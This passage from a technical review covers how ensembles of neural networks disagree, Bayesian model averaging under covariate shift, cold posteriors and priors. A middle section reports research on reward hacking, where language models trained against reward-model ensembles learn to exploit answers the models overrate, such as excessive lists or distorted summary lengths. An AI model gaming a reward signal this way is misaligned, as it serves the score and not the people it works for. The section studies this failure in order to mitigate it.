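Vieira and colleagues link this agreement to the smoothing effect of message passing. Let $z_i$ be the prediction at node $i$. The Dirichlet energy adds up the squared differences across the links of the graph:

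$$\mathcal E(z)=\sum_{\text{links }i,j}(z_i-z_j)^2 .$$

Suppose that every member fits the training nodes exactly and that the members' expected energy is at most $\rho$. Let $e$ be a member's deviation from the mean prediction $\bar f$. The deviations average to zero, so the expected energy of a member is $\mathcal E(\bar f)$ plus the expected energy of $e$. The mean prediction also fits the training nodes, so $\mathcal E(\bar f)$ is at least $\mathcal E_{\min}$, the minimum energy needed to fit them. The expected energy of the deviations is therefore at most $\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}$.

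At the training nodes the deviations are zero. Away from them, they can become large only by changing along the links, which uses energy. This gives a limit on the variance among members, summed over all nodes:

$$V_{\text{epi}}\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda$, computed from the graph, is small when some nodes connect poorly to the training nodes. If the fit at the training nodes is imperfect, a more general version of the bound adds a term for that error.

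In a row of three nodes with labels 0 and 1 at the ends, the lowest-energy prediction for the middle node is 0.5, so $\mathcal E_{\min}=0.5$, and $\lambda=2$. Setting $\rho=0.52$ leaves spare energy of 0.02, which limits the variance at the middle node to 0.01 and the standard deviation to 0.1. With nine unlabelled nodes between the ends, $\lambda$ falls to 0.098, and the same spare energy allows a total variance of up to 0.20 because predictions far from the labelled ends are less constrained.

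Message passing makes neighbouring nodes more alike, so it tends to keep $\rho$ low, although training can counteract this by increasing the weights. The bound is consistent with the stronger disagreement on Chameleon, where neighbours often have different values, but the researchers stress that a loose bound permits disagreement without causing it. The bound also covers only predictions for individual nodes. The members agreed just as closely on MolHIV, where each molecule gets one label, so smoothing between labelled and unlabelled nodes can't be the whole explanation.

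### Copies of one pretrained model

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model start from the same features, which may also limit how much they disagree. Researchers have studied this in reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They then train the language model to earn high scores, or generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Both methods tend to favor answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking or overoptimization.

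In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble almost always did better than one reward model. When they picked the best of many answers, they saw no overoptimization with two cautious ways of combining the scores, but they did see it with averaging when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, avoiding overoptimization also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

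Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences instead of the synthetic labels Coste and colleagues had used, and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. For the largest models on a summarization task, accuracy was 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

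The reward models disagreed more visibly when their scores were used to choose answers. Given 16 answers to the same prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, and they also overrated the answers that the others scored highest. On the summarization task, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting model in 85.3 per cent of cases with one reward model, 87.3 per cent with five models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and 90 per cent with five separately pretrained models. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, but it was trained on the same preferences and so could share some of their errors. A second judge, not trained on those preferences, also rated separate pretraining higher for summaries but showed no significant difference between the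 two kinds of ensemble for dialogue answers.

Different pretraining seeds thus gave more useful variety than different fine-tuning seeds. However, each pretraining seed also selected a different sample of the pretraining text, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from reaching other modes and how much from training on different data.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) shows that reward models can disagree even when they share the whole base model. It describes ten small scoring heads trained on the frozen features of a two-billion-weight language model. The variance of their rewards for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. These figures may overstate the disagreement that matters, because preference pairs determine only the difference between the rewards of two answers to a prompt. Two reward models can therefore differ by a constant for that prompt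 and still always choose the same answer. The heads also can't correct a shared feature that misleads all ten of them.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults that even the separately pretrained ensembles rewarded. After reinforcement learning with such an ensemble, about half of a dialogue model's answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. All the ensemble members rewarded these faults, so neither averaging their scores nor penalising disagreement could remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the answers far from the preference data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

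Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Let the error of scoring model $j$ be $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ models and the $u_j$ are independent with equal variance. As with the correlated gradients earlier, averaging divides the variance of the $u_j$ by $J$ but leaves the variance of $c$ unchanged. The disagreement between the models depends only on the $u_j$:

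$$\mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Suppose four models have no common error and individual errors of variance 1. Their disagreement is 0.75 and the variance of their average error is 0.25. If the common error instead has variance 0.9 and the individual errors 0.1, disagreement falls to 0.075 but the variance of the average error rises to 0.925, so the set of models that agrees more closely is less reliable.

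An error shared by every model looks the same in the scores as real quality. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would be unchanged, so separating the two requires an outside check. The same argument applies to an ensemble that predicts numbers, with the true answer in place of the true quality.

Selecting the answer with the highest average score makes an error shared by the models more harmful. If errors in the average score are Gaussian with variance $v$, the highest score among $K$ answers overstates that answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. With $K=32$, this limit is 1.3 for the four models without a shared error and 2.5 for the four with one.

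Averaging still helped in the paper's tests. Five scoring models each scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by their average score gave a correct answer in 10.0 per cent of cases, 2.8 points more than choosing by a single model's score did on average (confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). The average score also overstated the quality of the answers less than single models' scores did. The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3 per cent of the time, so these results may not hold for stronger models. In another test, averaging four scoring models reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would have.

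Models with different designs can share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli found that nine language models used as judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. This is consistent with the Jensen inequality, which guarantees an improvement over the average member but not over the best one.

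### Observations that would separate the accounts

Varying network width and the amount of data separately would test what disagreement measures. If it measures missing data, adding examples near an input should reduce it, and widening the networks should change it little. If it measures missing capacity, widening the networks should reduce it even with the same data. Disagreement among Kirsch's digit classifiers did fall when only their width increased, as the random-feature theory predicts, but this doesn't rule out an effect of data as well.

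Language models pretrained from several seeds allow the same test at a larger scale. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares seeds in three model families. All members of an ensemble train on the same text, so the effect of the seed isn't mixed with the effect of different data, as it was in the reward-model experiment. In the Pythia family, every model size trained on 300 billion tokens, so the amount of data can't explain a change in disagreement with size. In the Delphi family, the training set grew from 1.2 to 160 billion tokens across the models, which makes the effects of size and data harder to separate.

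Data collection is a practical test, because new labels should help most where disagreement reflects ignorance. In a toy problem, Depeweg and colleagues got better results by choosing points by epistemic uncertainty than by total uncertainty. However, Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that choosing examples for language reward models by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because their models shared one pretrained base. Repeating the experiment with separately pretrained models would test this explanation.

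For predictions on unfamiliar inputs, the fairest comparison is between an ensemble and a larger single network with the same score on familiar data. Abe and colleagues made this comparison on new photographs of known classes and found no advantage for the ensemble. An advantage on images of unknown classes would support the view that disagreement adds information. In regression, one could also extend the test by Vieira and colleagues by keeping the ensemble's mean predictions but replacing the disagreement on each input with the average. If the NLL on unfamiliar inputs got worse, the ensemble must have disagreed more where its errors were larger.

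## When does averaging over the posterior do worse than one network?

Averaging over the posterior can be much less accurate than using one network when inputs differ from the training data. The strongest evidence comes from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most faithful way of sampling the posterior. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes HMC results for a 20-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-10. On clean photographs, the average over HMC samples was more than 5 points more accurate than a MAP solution. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the HMC average classified 44 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the MAP solution.

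The samples came from the earlier study of posterior geometry by Izmailov and colleagues. For most of the 16 types of corruption they tried, the average of 720 sampled networks did worse at high severity than one network trained by gradient descent. They suggest that when a Bayesian method does better than ordinary training on corrupted images, it may be approximating the posterior poorly.

### Smaller networks on digits and photographs

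To find the cause, Izmailov and colleagues used two networks small enough to sample repeatedly. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units. The other had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They compared 90 samples from one HMC chain with a single MAP solution and with a deep ensemble of ten networks.

When the convolutional network was trained on MNIST digits and tested on house numbers, HMC was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than either alternative. With fully connected networks, all the methods did about equally well. Under fog and increased brightness, the convolutional ensemble stayed above 90 per cent accuracy, while HMC with one choice of prior did no better than guessing. HMC did best on digits that were sheared, scaled, rotated or shifted.

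Results were similar for the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. HMC beat the ensemble on clean photographs but did worse than even MAP on every type of noise. On photographs of the same classes from another collection, HMC beat MAP but not the ensemble. Its log predictive density and calibration on corrupted images were better than MAP's on average, but much worse than the ensemble's at high severity.

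The table shows the accuracy of the fully connected network on MNIST, with mean-field variational inference for comparison.

| Test digits | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

A shortage of samples doesn't explain the losses. Under changed brightness, HMC's accuracy was 22.3 per cent with 100 samples and 23.4 per cent with 1,200.

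### Weights that keep their prior

Digits sit in the middle of their images, so some pixels near the edge are zero in every training example. Let $u$ be the first-layer weights attached to those pixels and $v$ all the other weights. During training, $u$ is always multiplied by zero, so the likelihood depends on $v$ alone. If the prior treats the two groups as independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(u,v\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid v)\,p(v)}{p(\mathcal D)}\;p(u).$$

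The fraction is the posterior of $v$, so the posterior of $u$ is the same as its prior, however many training examples there are. MAP sets $u$ to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior.

The difference has an effect only when those pixels are nonzero. Suppose a corruption raises 100 of them from 0 to 0.5, and each weight $u_j$ has a prior variance of 1. The input to a hidden unit then changes by $\sum_j0.5\,u_j$, which has variance $100\times0.5^2=25$ and standard deviation 5. For the MAP solution, the change is zero. The digit experiments used a smaller prior variance, 0.01, but pixel noise with a standard deviation of 3. Across 100 such pixels, that noise would still produce a change with a standard deviation of 3.

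These changes average to zero across posterior samples, so model averaging cancels them in a model that is linear in its weights, such as Bayesian linear regression, where the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. ReLU units prevent this cancellation because they set negative values to zero and keep positive ones. With noise of standard deviation 5, a unit whose clean input is 1 outputs 2.53 on average instead of 1, and a unit whose clean input is $-1$ outputs 1.53 on average instead of 0. Later layers then receive values unlike those in training.

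The individual samples being averaged are also much less accurate than the single network. In the earlier study's noise test on MNIST, a network trained by gradient descent was about 60 per cent accurate at a noise standard deviation of 3, while individual HMC samples were only about 20 per cent accurate. Averaging the samples improved their accuracy, but it remained below that of the single network.

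### Dependencies among the inputs

Few datasets have many inputs that are always zero, but the lemma also covers combinations of inputs. Suppose that every training input satisfies $c^\top x=0$ for some vector $c$ of length 1. In the earlier model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, whose two inputs were equal in every training example, $c=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Split a hidden unit's incoming weights $w$ into a part along $c$ and a remainder $w_\perp$:

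$$w^\top x=(c^\top w)(c^\top x)+w_\perp^\top x .$$

The first product is zero for every training input. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance $\tau^2$, then $c^\top w$ is independent of $w_\perp$ and also has variance $\tau^2$. The lemma applies again, so $c^\top w$ keeps its prior while MAP sets it to zero. A test input with $c^\top x=\delta$ therefore adds a random amount with standard deviation $\tau|\delta|$ to the unit's input. If the combination is a nonzero constant, the same argument works if we treat the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

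Izmailov and colleagues tested this on the digits by projecting the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the directions with almost no variation, the HMC samples were spread almost exactly as in the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise added along the 50 least variable directions hurt HMC but hardly affected MAP. HMC and MAP were about equally robust to noise along the 50 most variable directions.

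A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch of an image, so only dependencies within patches matter. Shifting a digit leaves the patches essentially unchanged, which fits HMC's good results on shifted digits. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction and breaks any dependency. Deeper layers can have the same problem if a hidden unit outputs zero for every training example but not for a test input.

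Very small training sets create more of these directions, and HMC can then do badly on ordinary test images. With 50 training digits, the fully connected network was 53.4 per cent accurate with HMC and 66.4 per cent with MAP. With 1,000 digits, it was 90.3 per cent accurate with HMC and 90.2 per cent with MAP. However, Raina and Schmah found that Bayesian methods detected unfamiliar inputs better than the corresponding ordinary methods after training on 5,000 images or fewer.

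### Why deep ensembles escape

Each member of a deep ensemble is approximately a MAP solution. As in the model with two equal inputs, weight decay removes the part of the weights that the data don't constrain. Without weight decay, that part stays at its starting value, which is normally small. In both cases, the unused directions have little effect on the members' predictions or their average. When Izmailov and colleagues trained single networks without weight decay from larger starting weights, the networks became less robust to most corruptions. Part of an ensemble's robustness therefore comes from how its weights are initialized rather than from covering several modes.

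SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also stay close to solutions found by gradient descent. Mean-field inference is partly protected because it underestimates the variance of some combinations of weights. In the earlier example of two equal inputs, suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data determine the sum of the two weights with precision 100. In the exact posterior, the difference between the weights, divided by $\sqrt2$, still has variance 1. A factorised Gaussian can make the sum precise only by making each weight precise, so it gives both weights and their scaled difference a variance of about 0.01. A pixel that is always zero is an exception because its weight is independent of the others. Mean-field inference gives that weight its prior variance, which may be why it did worse than MAP under Gaussian noise.

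A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would reproduce the free directions exactly and would fail in the same way if its predictions came from sampled networks. The linearised Laplace approximation would keep the MAP output as its mean and increase only the variance. A user may well want this when an input breaks a pattern in the training data.

The failure occurs even if the posterior of $v$ has only one mode, so it isn't evidence that combining separate solutions is harmful. It does show that a closer approximation to the posterior can give worse predictions, so being more Bayesian than MAP isn't enough to explain an ensemble's good results under corruption.

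### A prior fitted to the inputs

If a weight will keep its prior, the prior should be sensible for inputs that break the training pattern. Izmailov and colleagues replace the usual prior on the first layer with

$$p(w)=\mathcal N\bigl(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I\bigr),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs don't vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the random change in the worked example would have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 5. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches.

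This prior uses only the inputs, and the likelihood concerns the labels given the inputs, so fitting the prior to the data does not use the same evidence twice. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) states the general rule that a prior may depend on the training inputs but not on their labels.

With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles for the fully connected network on digits and the convolutional network on photographs. The prior helped most with noise and with images from other collections. For the convolutional network on digits, it raised accuracy from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent under Gaussian noise and from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent under impulse noise.

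The covariance prior did little for the convolutional network under fog or changed brightness. Both corruptions raise the average pixel value, and adding a constant $b$ to every pixel changes a convolutional filter's output by $b$ times the sum of the filter's weights. A separate prior that keeps this sum near zero greatly improved accuracy under those two corruptions but not under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, HMC did worse than MAP under changed contrast even with the covariance prior.

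The covariance prior can also favour misleading inputs. In one test, ten pixels indicated the class in the training images but not in the test images. Those pixels accounted for much of the variation in the training images, so the prior allowed them large weights. The fully connected network's accuracy was 90.8 per cent with the ordinary prior and 87.0 per cent with the covariance prior.

The repair assumes that an input direction that doesn't vary in the training data is irrelevant. That is reasonable for the black border around a digit. But if a medical measurement was normal for every patient in the training set, an abnormal value might be the most important fact about the next patient. With weights near zero for that measurement, the network would ignore the abnormal value and be no less certain of its prediction.

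If an input feature hardly varies in training, its effect is nearly indistinguishable from a constant term, so the ordinary posterior allows both small and large coefficients for it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses this by making the prior depend on the test input as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. It reports better accuracy and calibration under covariate shift than existing methods.

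### Cooling the posterior

Another proposed repair sharpens the whole posterior by raising it to a power:

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto\bigl(p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}.$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 for the ordinary posterior. A value below 1 gives a cold posterior, which approaches the MAP solution as $T$ goes to zero. This differs from temperature scaling of logits, which changes a network's outputs without changing the distribution of its weights.

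Cooling multiplies the variance of a Gaussian prior by $T$. At $T=0.01$, the standard deviation of the unconstrained weights in the worked example falls from 1 to 0.1, and that of the change in the hidden unit's input falls from 5 to 0.5. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) distinguishes cooling from tempering, which raises only the likelihood to a power. Tempering would not help here, because the unconstrained weights would keep their full prior variance.

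Lowering the posterior's temperature gave mixed results. In the earlier noise test on MNIST, HMC at $T=0.001$ was about as robust as a network trained by gradient descent. In the covariate-shift study, a temperature of 0.01 improved accuracy under some types of noise but lowered it when images had altered brightness or added stripes. The average improvement over all the MNIST corruptions was not significant.

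Cold posteriors first drew attention because they improved accuracy on familiar inputs. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) caused concern by reporting that Bayesian networks needed cooling to match ordinary training, since $T=1$ should be best if the prior and likelihood are right and the inference is exact. Izmailov and colleagues reran their code and traced the effect on CIFAR-10 to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. With augmentation, cooling to $T=0.1$ raised accuracy from 87.5 to 91.1 per cent, but without it, cooling lowered accuracy from 86.9 to 85.2 per cent.

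One explanation is that the likelihood undercounts the evidence. If three people independently gave an image the same label and the dataset records it once, the correct likelihood is the cube of the usual one. Augmentation similarly supplies more information than the usual likelihood includes. The thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a wrong prior or likelihood makes cooling useful only if the ordinary posterior underfits. It also shows that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model. In regression with Gaussian noise, for example, cooling means multiplying both the noise variance and the prior variance by $T$.

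The review *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that no explanation so far fully accounts for the effect. It notes that heavy-tailed priors and better models of label noise reduce the effect, and that accounting for data augmentation doesn't always remove it.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, November 2026) reports that the benefit of cooling depends more on the approximation than on the choice among simple priors. The experiments covered four priors and seven methods on three image datasets, without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. Cooling strongly improved mean-field methods, gave mixed results with the Laplace approximation, and changed little for sets of networks that repel one another. Switching between Gaussian and heavy-tailed priors made almost no difference. All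 the tests used familiar images, so they don't show whether cooling protects against changed inputs.

Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation from *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026), which shows that mean-field inference can make the weights too certain but the predictions too uncertain. In the earlier network with three ReLU units, for example, variations in independent weights could not cancel at the training examples as variations in correlated weights did, so even small weight variances produce unwanted variation in the output. Cooling reduces this variation.

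Cooling the posterior also helps in some reinforcement learning. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested a Bayesian version of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, on simplified Atari games at five temperatures with 50 random seeds. Lower temperatures clearly gave better scores. This is surprising because the method relies on uncertainty to explore, and the paper examines the priors as a possible cause.

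### Certainty far from the data

Besides leaving too much uncertainty in the wrong places, the posterior can also leave too little. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, question the assumption that the exact posterior will be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a model with only two possible functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule one out, the posterior is certain of the other's predictions everywhere, including where there are no data.

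What matters is the prior over functions, which a network's design and its prior over weights together determine. A Gaussian process makes this easy to see. Its prior is a kernel $k(x,x')$, the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After one noise-free observation at $x_1$, the posterior variance is

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)} .$$

The table gives this variance for three priors after an observation at $x_1=1$.

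| Prior over functions | Kernel | At $x=1$ | At $x=2$ | At $x=11$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines through the origin | $xx'$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth functions | $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ | 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Functions with period 5 | $e^{-2\sin^2(\pi(x-x')/5)}$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

All three posteriors are exact, but variance rises with distance from the data only in the one for smooth functions, which uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel.

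D'Angelo and Henning computed the kernels of infinitely wide networks and tested them on points in two clusters. With an RBF kernel, uncertainty was low at the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, uncertainty followed the data much less closely, because the prior variance changes with the input and the covariance doesn't simply reflect distance. HMC on finite networks gave similar patterns, so the approximation did not cause this. A network with cosine activations behaved much like the RBF kernel.

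In an experiment on pairs of MNIST digits, the most uncertain familiar test image had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This shows that a familiar input can rank as more uncertain than an unfamiliar one, but not how often that happens. The exact posterior can detect unfamiliar inputs fairly well in practice. The HMC samples that did badly on corrupted photographs separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for an ensemble of 50 networks. But a detector that used distances in one network's internal features scored 0.991.

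Low uncertainty far from the data is sometimes correct. When D'Angelo and Henning fitted a function known to be periodic, a periodic prior gave a mean squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for an RBF prior. Its uncertainty also stayed low well outside the training range, which is appropriate if the pattern continues. They conclude that prior knowledge that improves predictions can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

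*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also found that good accuracy doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates. The study trained small regression networks on one part of a curve and tested them on the rest. HMC with ReLU units was the most robust in accuracy, so approximating the posterior closely doesn't always hurt on unfamiliar inputs. But some predictions in these tests were so overconfident that their intervals almost never contained the true value.

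### Asking for uncertainty directly

A modeller who wants uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can write it into the prior. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, argue that independent Gaussian priors on weights say little about how the resulting functions behave away from the data. They add noise to each training input to get a nearby unfamiliar input $\tilde x$, and specify a wide distribution $p_0$ for the answer there. For a single network, the training loss is

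$$-\mathbb E\bigl[\log p(y\mid x,w)\bigr]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(p_0(\tilde y\mid\tilde x)\,\|\,p(\tilde y\mid\tilde x,w)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $p_0$ has a standard deviation of 1 and the network predicts the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 47 nats. It is zero if the network's standard deviation is also 1. In a Bayesian network, the penalty applies to the distribution of the mean output, so it raises epistemic uncertainty.

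Hafner and colleagues tested this on a sine curve, with training data available in only two bands. They began with ten examples and repeatedly added the ones expected to be most informative. Over 20 runs, the networks with the new prior improved as data was added, while an ordinary network and a mean-field one overfitted. They hope that uncertainty just outside the training data will spread to everything further away. The networks discussed earlier that were trained on noise images give reason for doubt, since their uncertainty carried over to house numbers but not to photographs resembling the training set.

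D'Angelo and Henning raise a more general difficulty with methods that give a network a chosen prior over functions. These methods impose the prior on a chosen set of inputs, and it may behave differently elsewhere. Choosing the set resembles training on examples of unfamiliar data, so someone still has to anticipate what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, change the input instead of the prior. Their robot predicts collisions from camera images. A generative model, trained on the same images as the predictor, turns an unfamiliar image $x^*$ into several familiar ones that might correspond to it, and the prediction averages over them:

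$$p(y\mid x^*)=\int p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\,p(x\mid x^*)\,dx .$$

An unfamiliar ceiling colour may lead to different reconstructions that all predict the same outcome, so uncertainty stays low, whereas an unfamiliar obstacle should lead to some reconstructions that predict a collision and some that don't. The method improved four existing ways of estimating uncertainty, but it isn't guaranteed to work, because the generative model may itself behave unpredictably on an unfamiliar image.

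More training data won't necessarily make the choice of prior harmless. Fisher and Marzouk's predictions kept some spread as data and network grew in proportion, which they describe as an inability to forget the prior completely. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) learns priors from data and argues that this is a better use of today's plentiful data than computing posteriors from dubious priors.

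### When every network is wrong

All these posteriors include a good solution. In the covariate-shift experiments, the MAP network was robust, and averaging did worse because the posterior failed to narrow. Narrowing becomes the problem when no setting of the weights gives the right answer.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5, but the model class contains only network A, which always predicts 0.3, and network B, which always predicts 0.75. The expected log scores are $-0.780$ for A and $-0.837$ for B, so the data favour A by an average of 0.057 nats per observation. After 200 observations, half of them events, A is about 84,000 times as probable as B if they had equal prior probability.

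The posterior average is then 0.3. The epistemic variance is almost zero, although the prediction is badly wrong. An equal average of A and B would predict 0.525 and score $-0.694$, close to the best possible $-0.693$, but as the data accumulate, the posterior settles on the best single network instead of the best combination. Izmailov and colleagues cite work on this failure going back to 2000, including Minka's "Bayesian model averaging is not model combination."

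On familiar inputs, a posterior concentrated on network A does no worse than the best single network, measured by log score. It can do worse on unfamiliar inputs, because the training data might slightly favour A even though network B handles the new inputs better. A deep ensemble would give both networks equal weight, which protects the user if both are wrong but makes predictions less accurate if A is correct.
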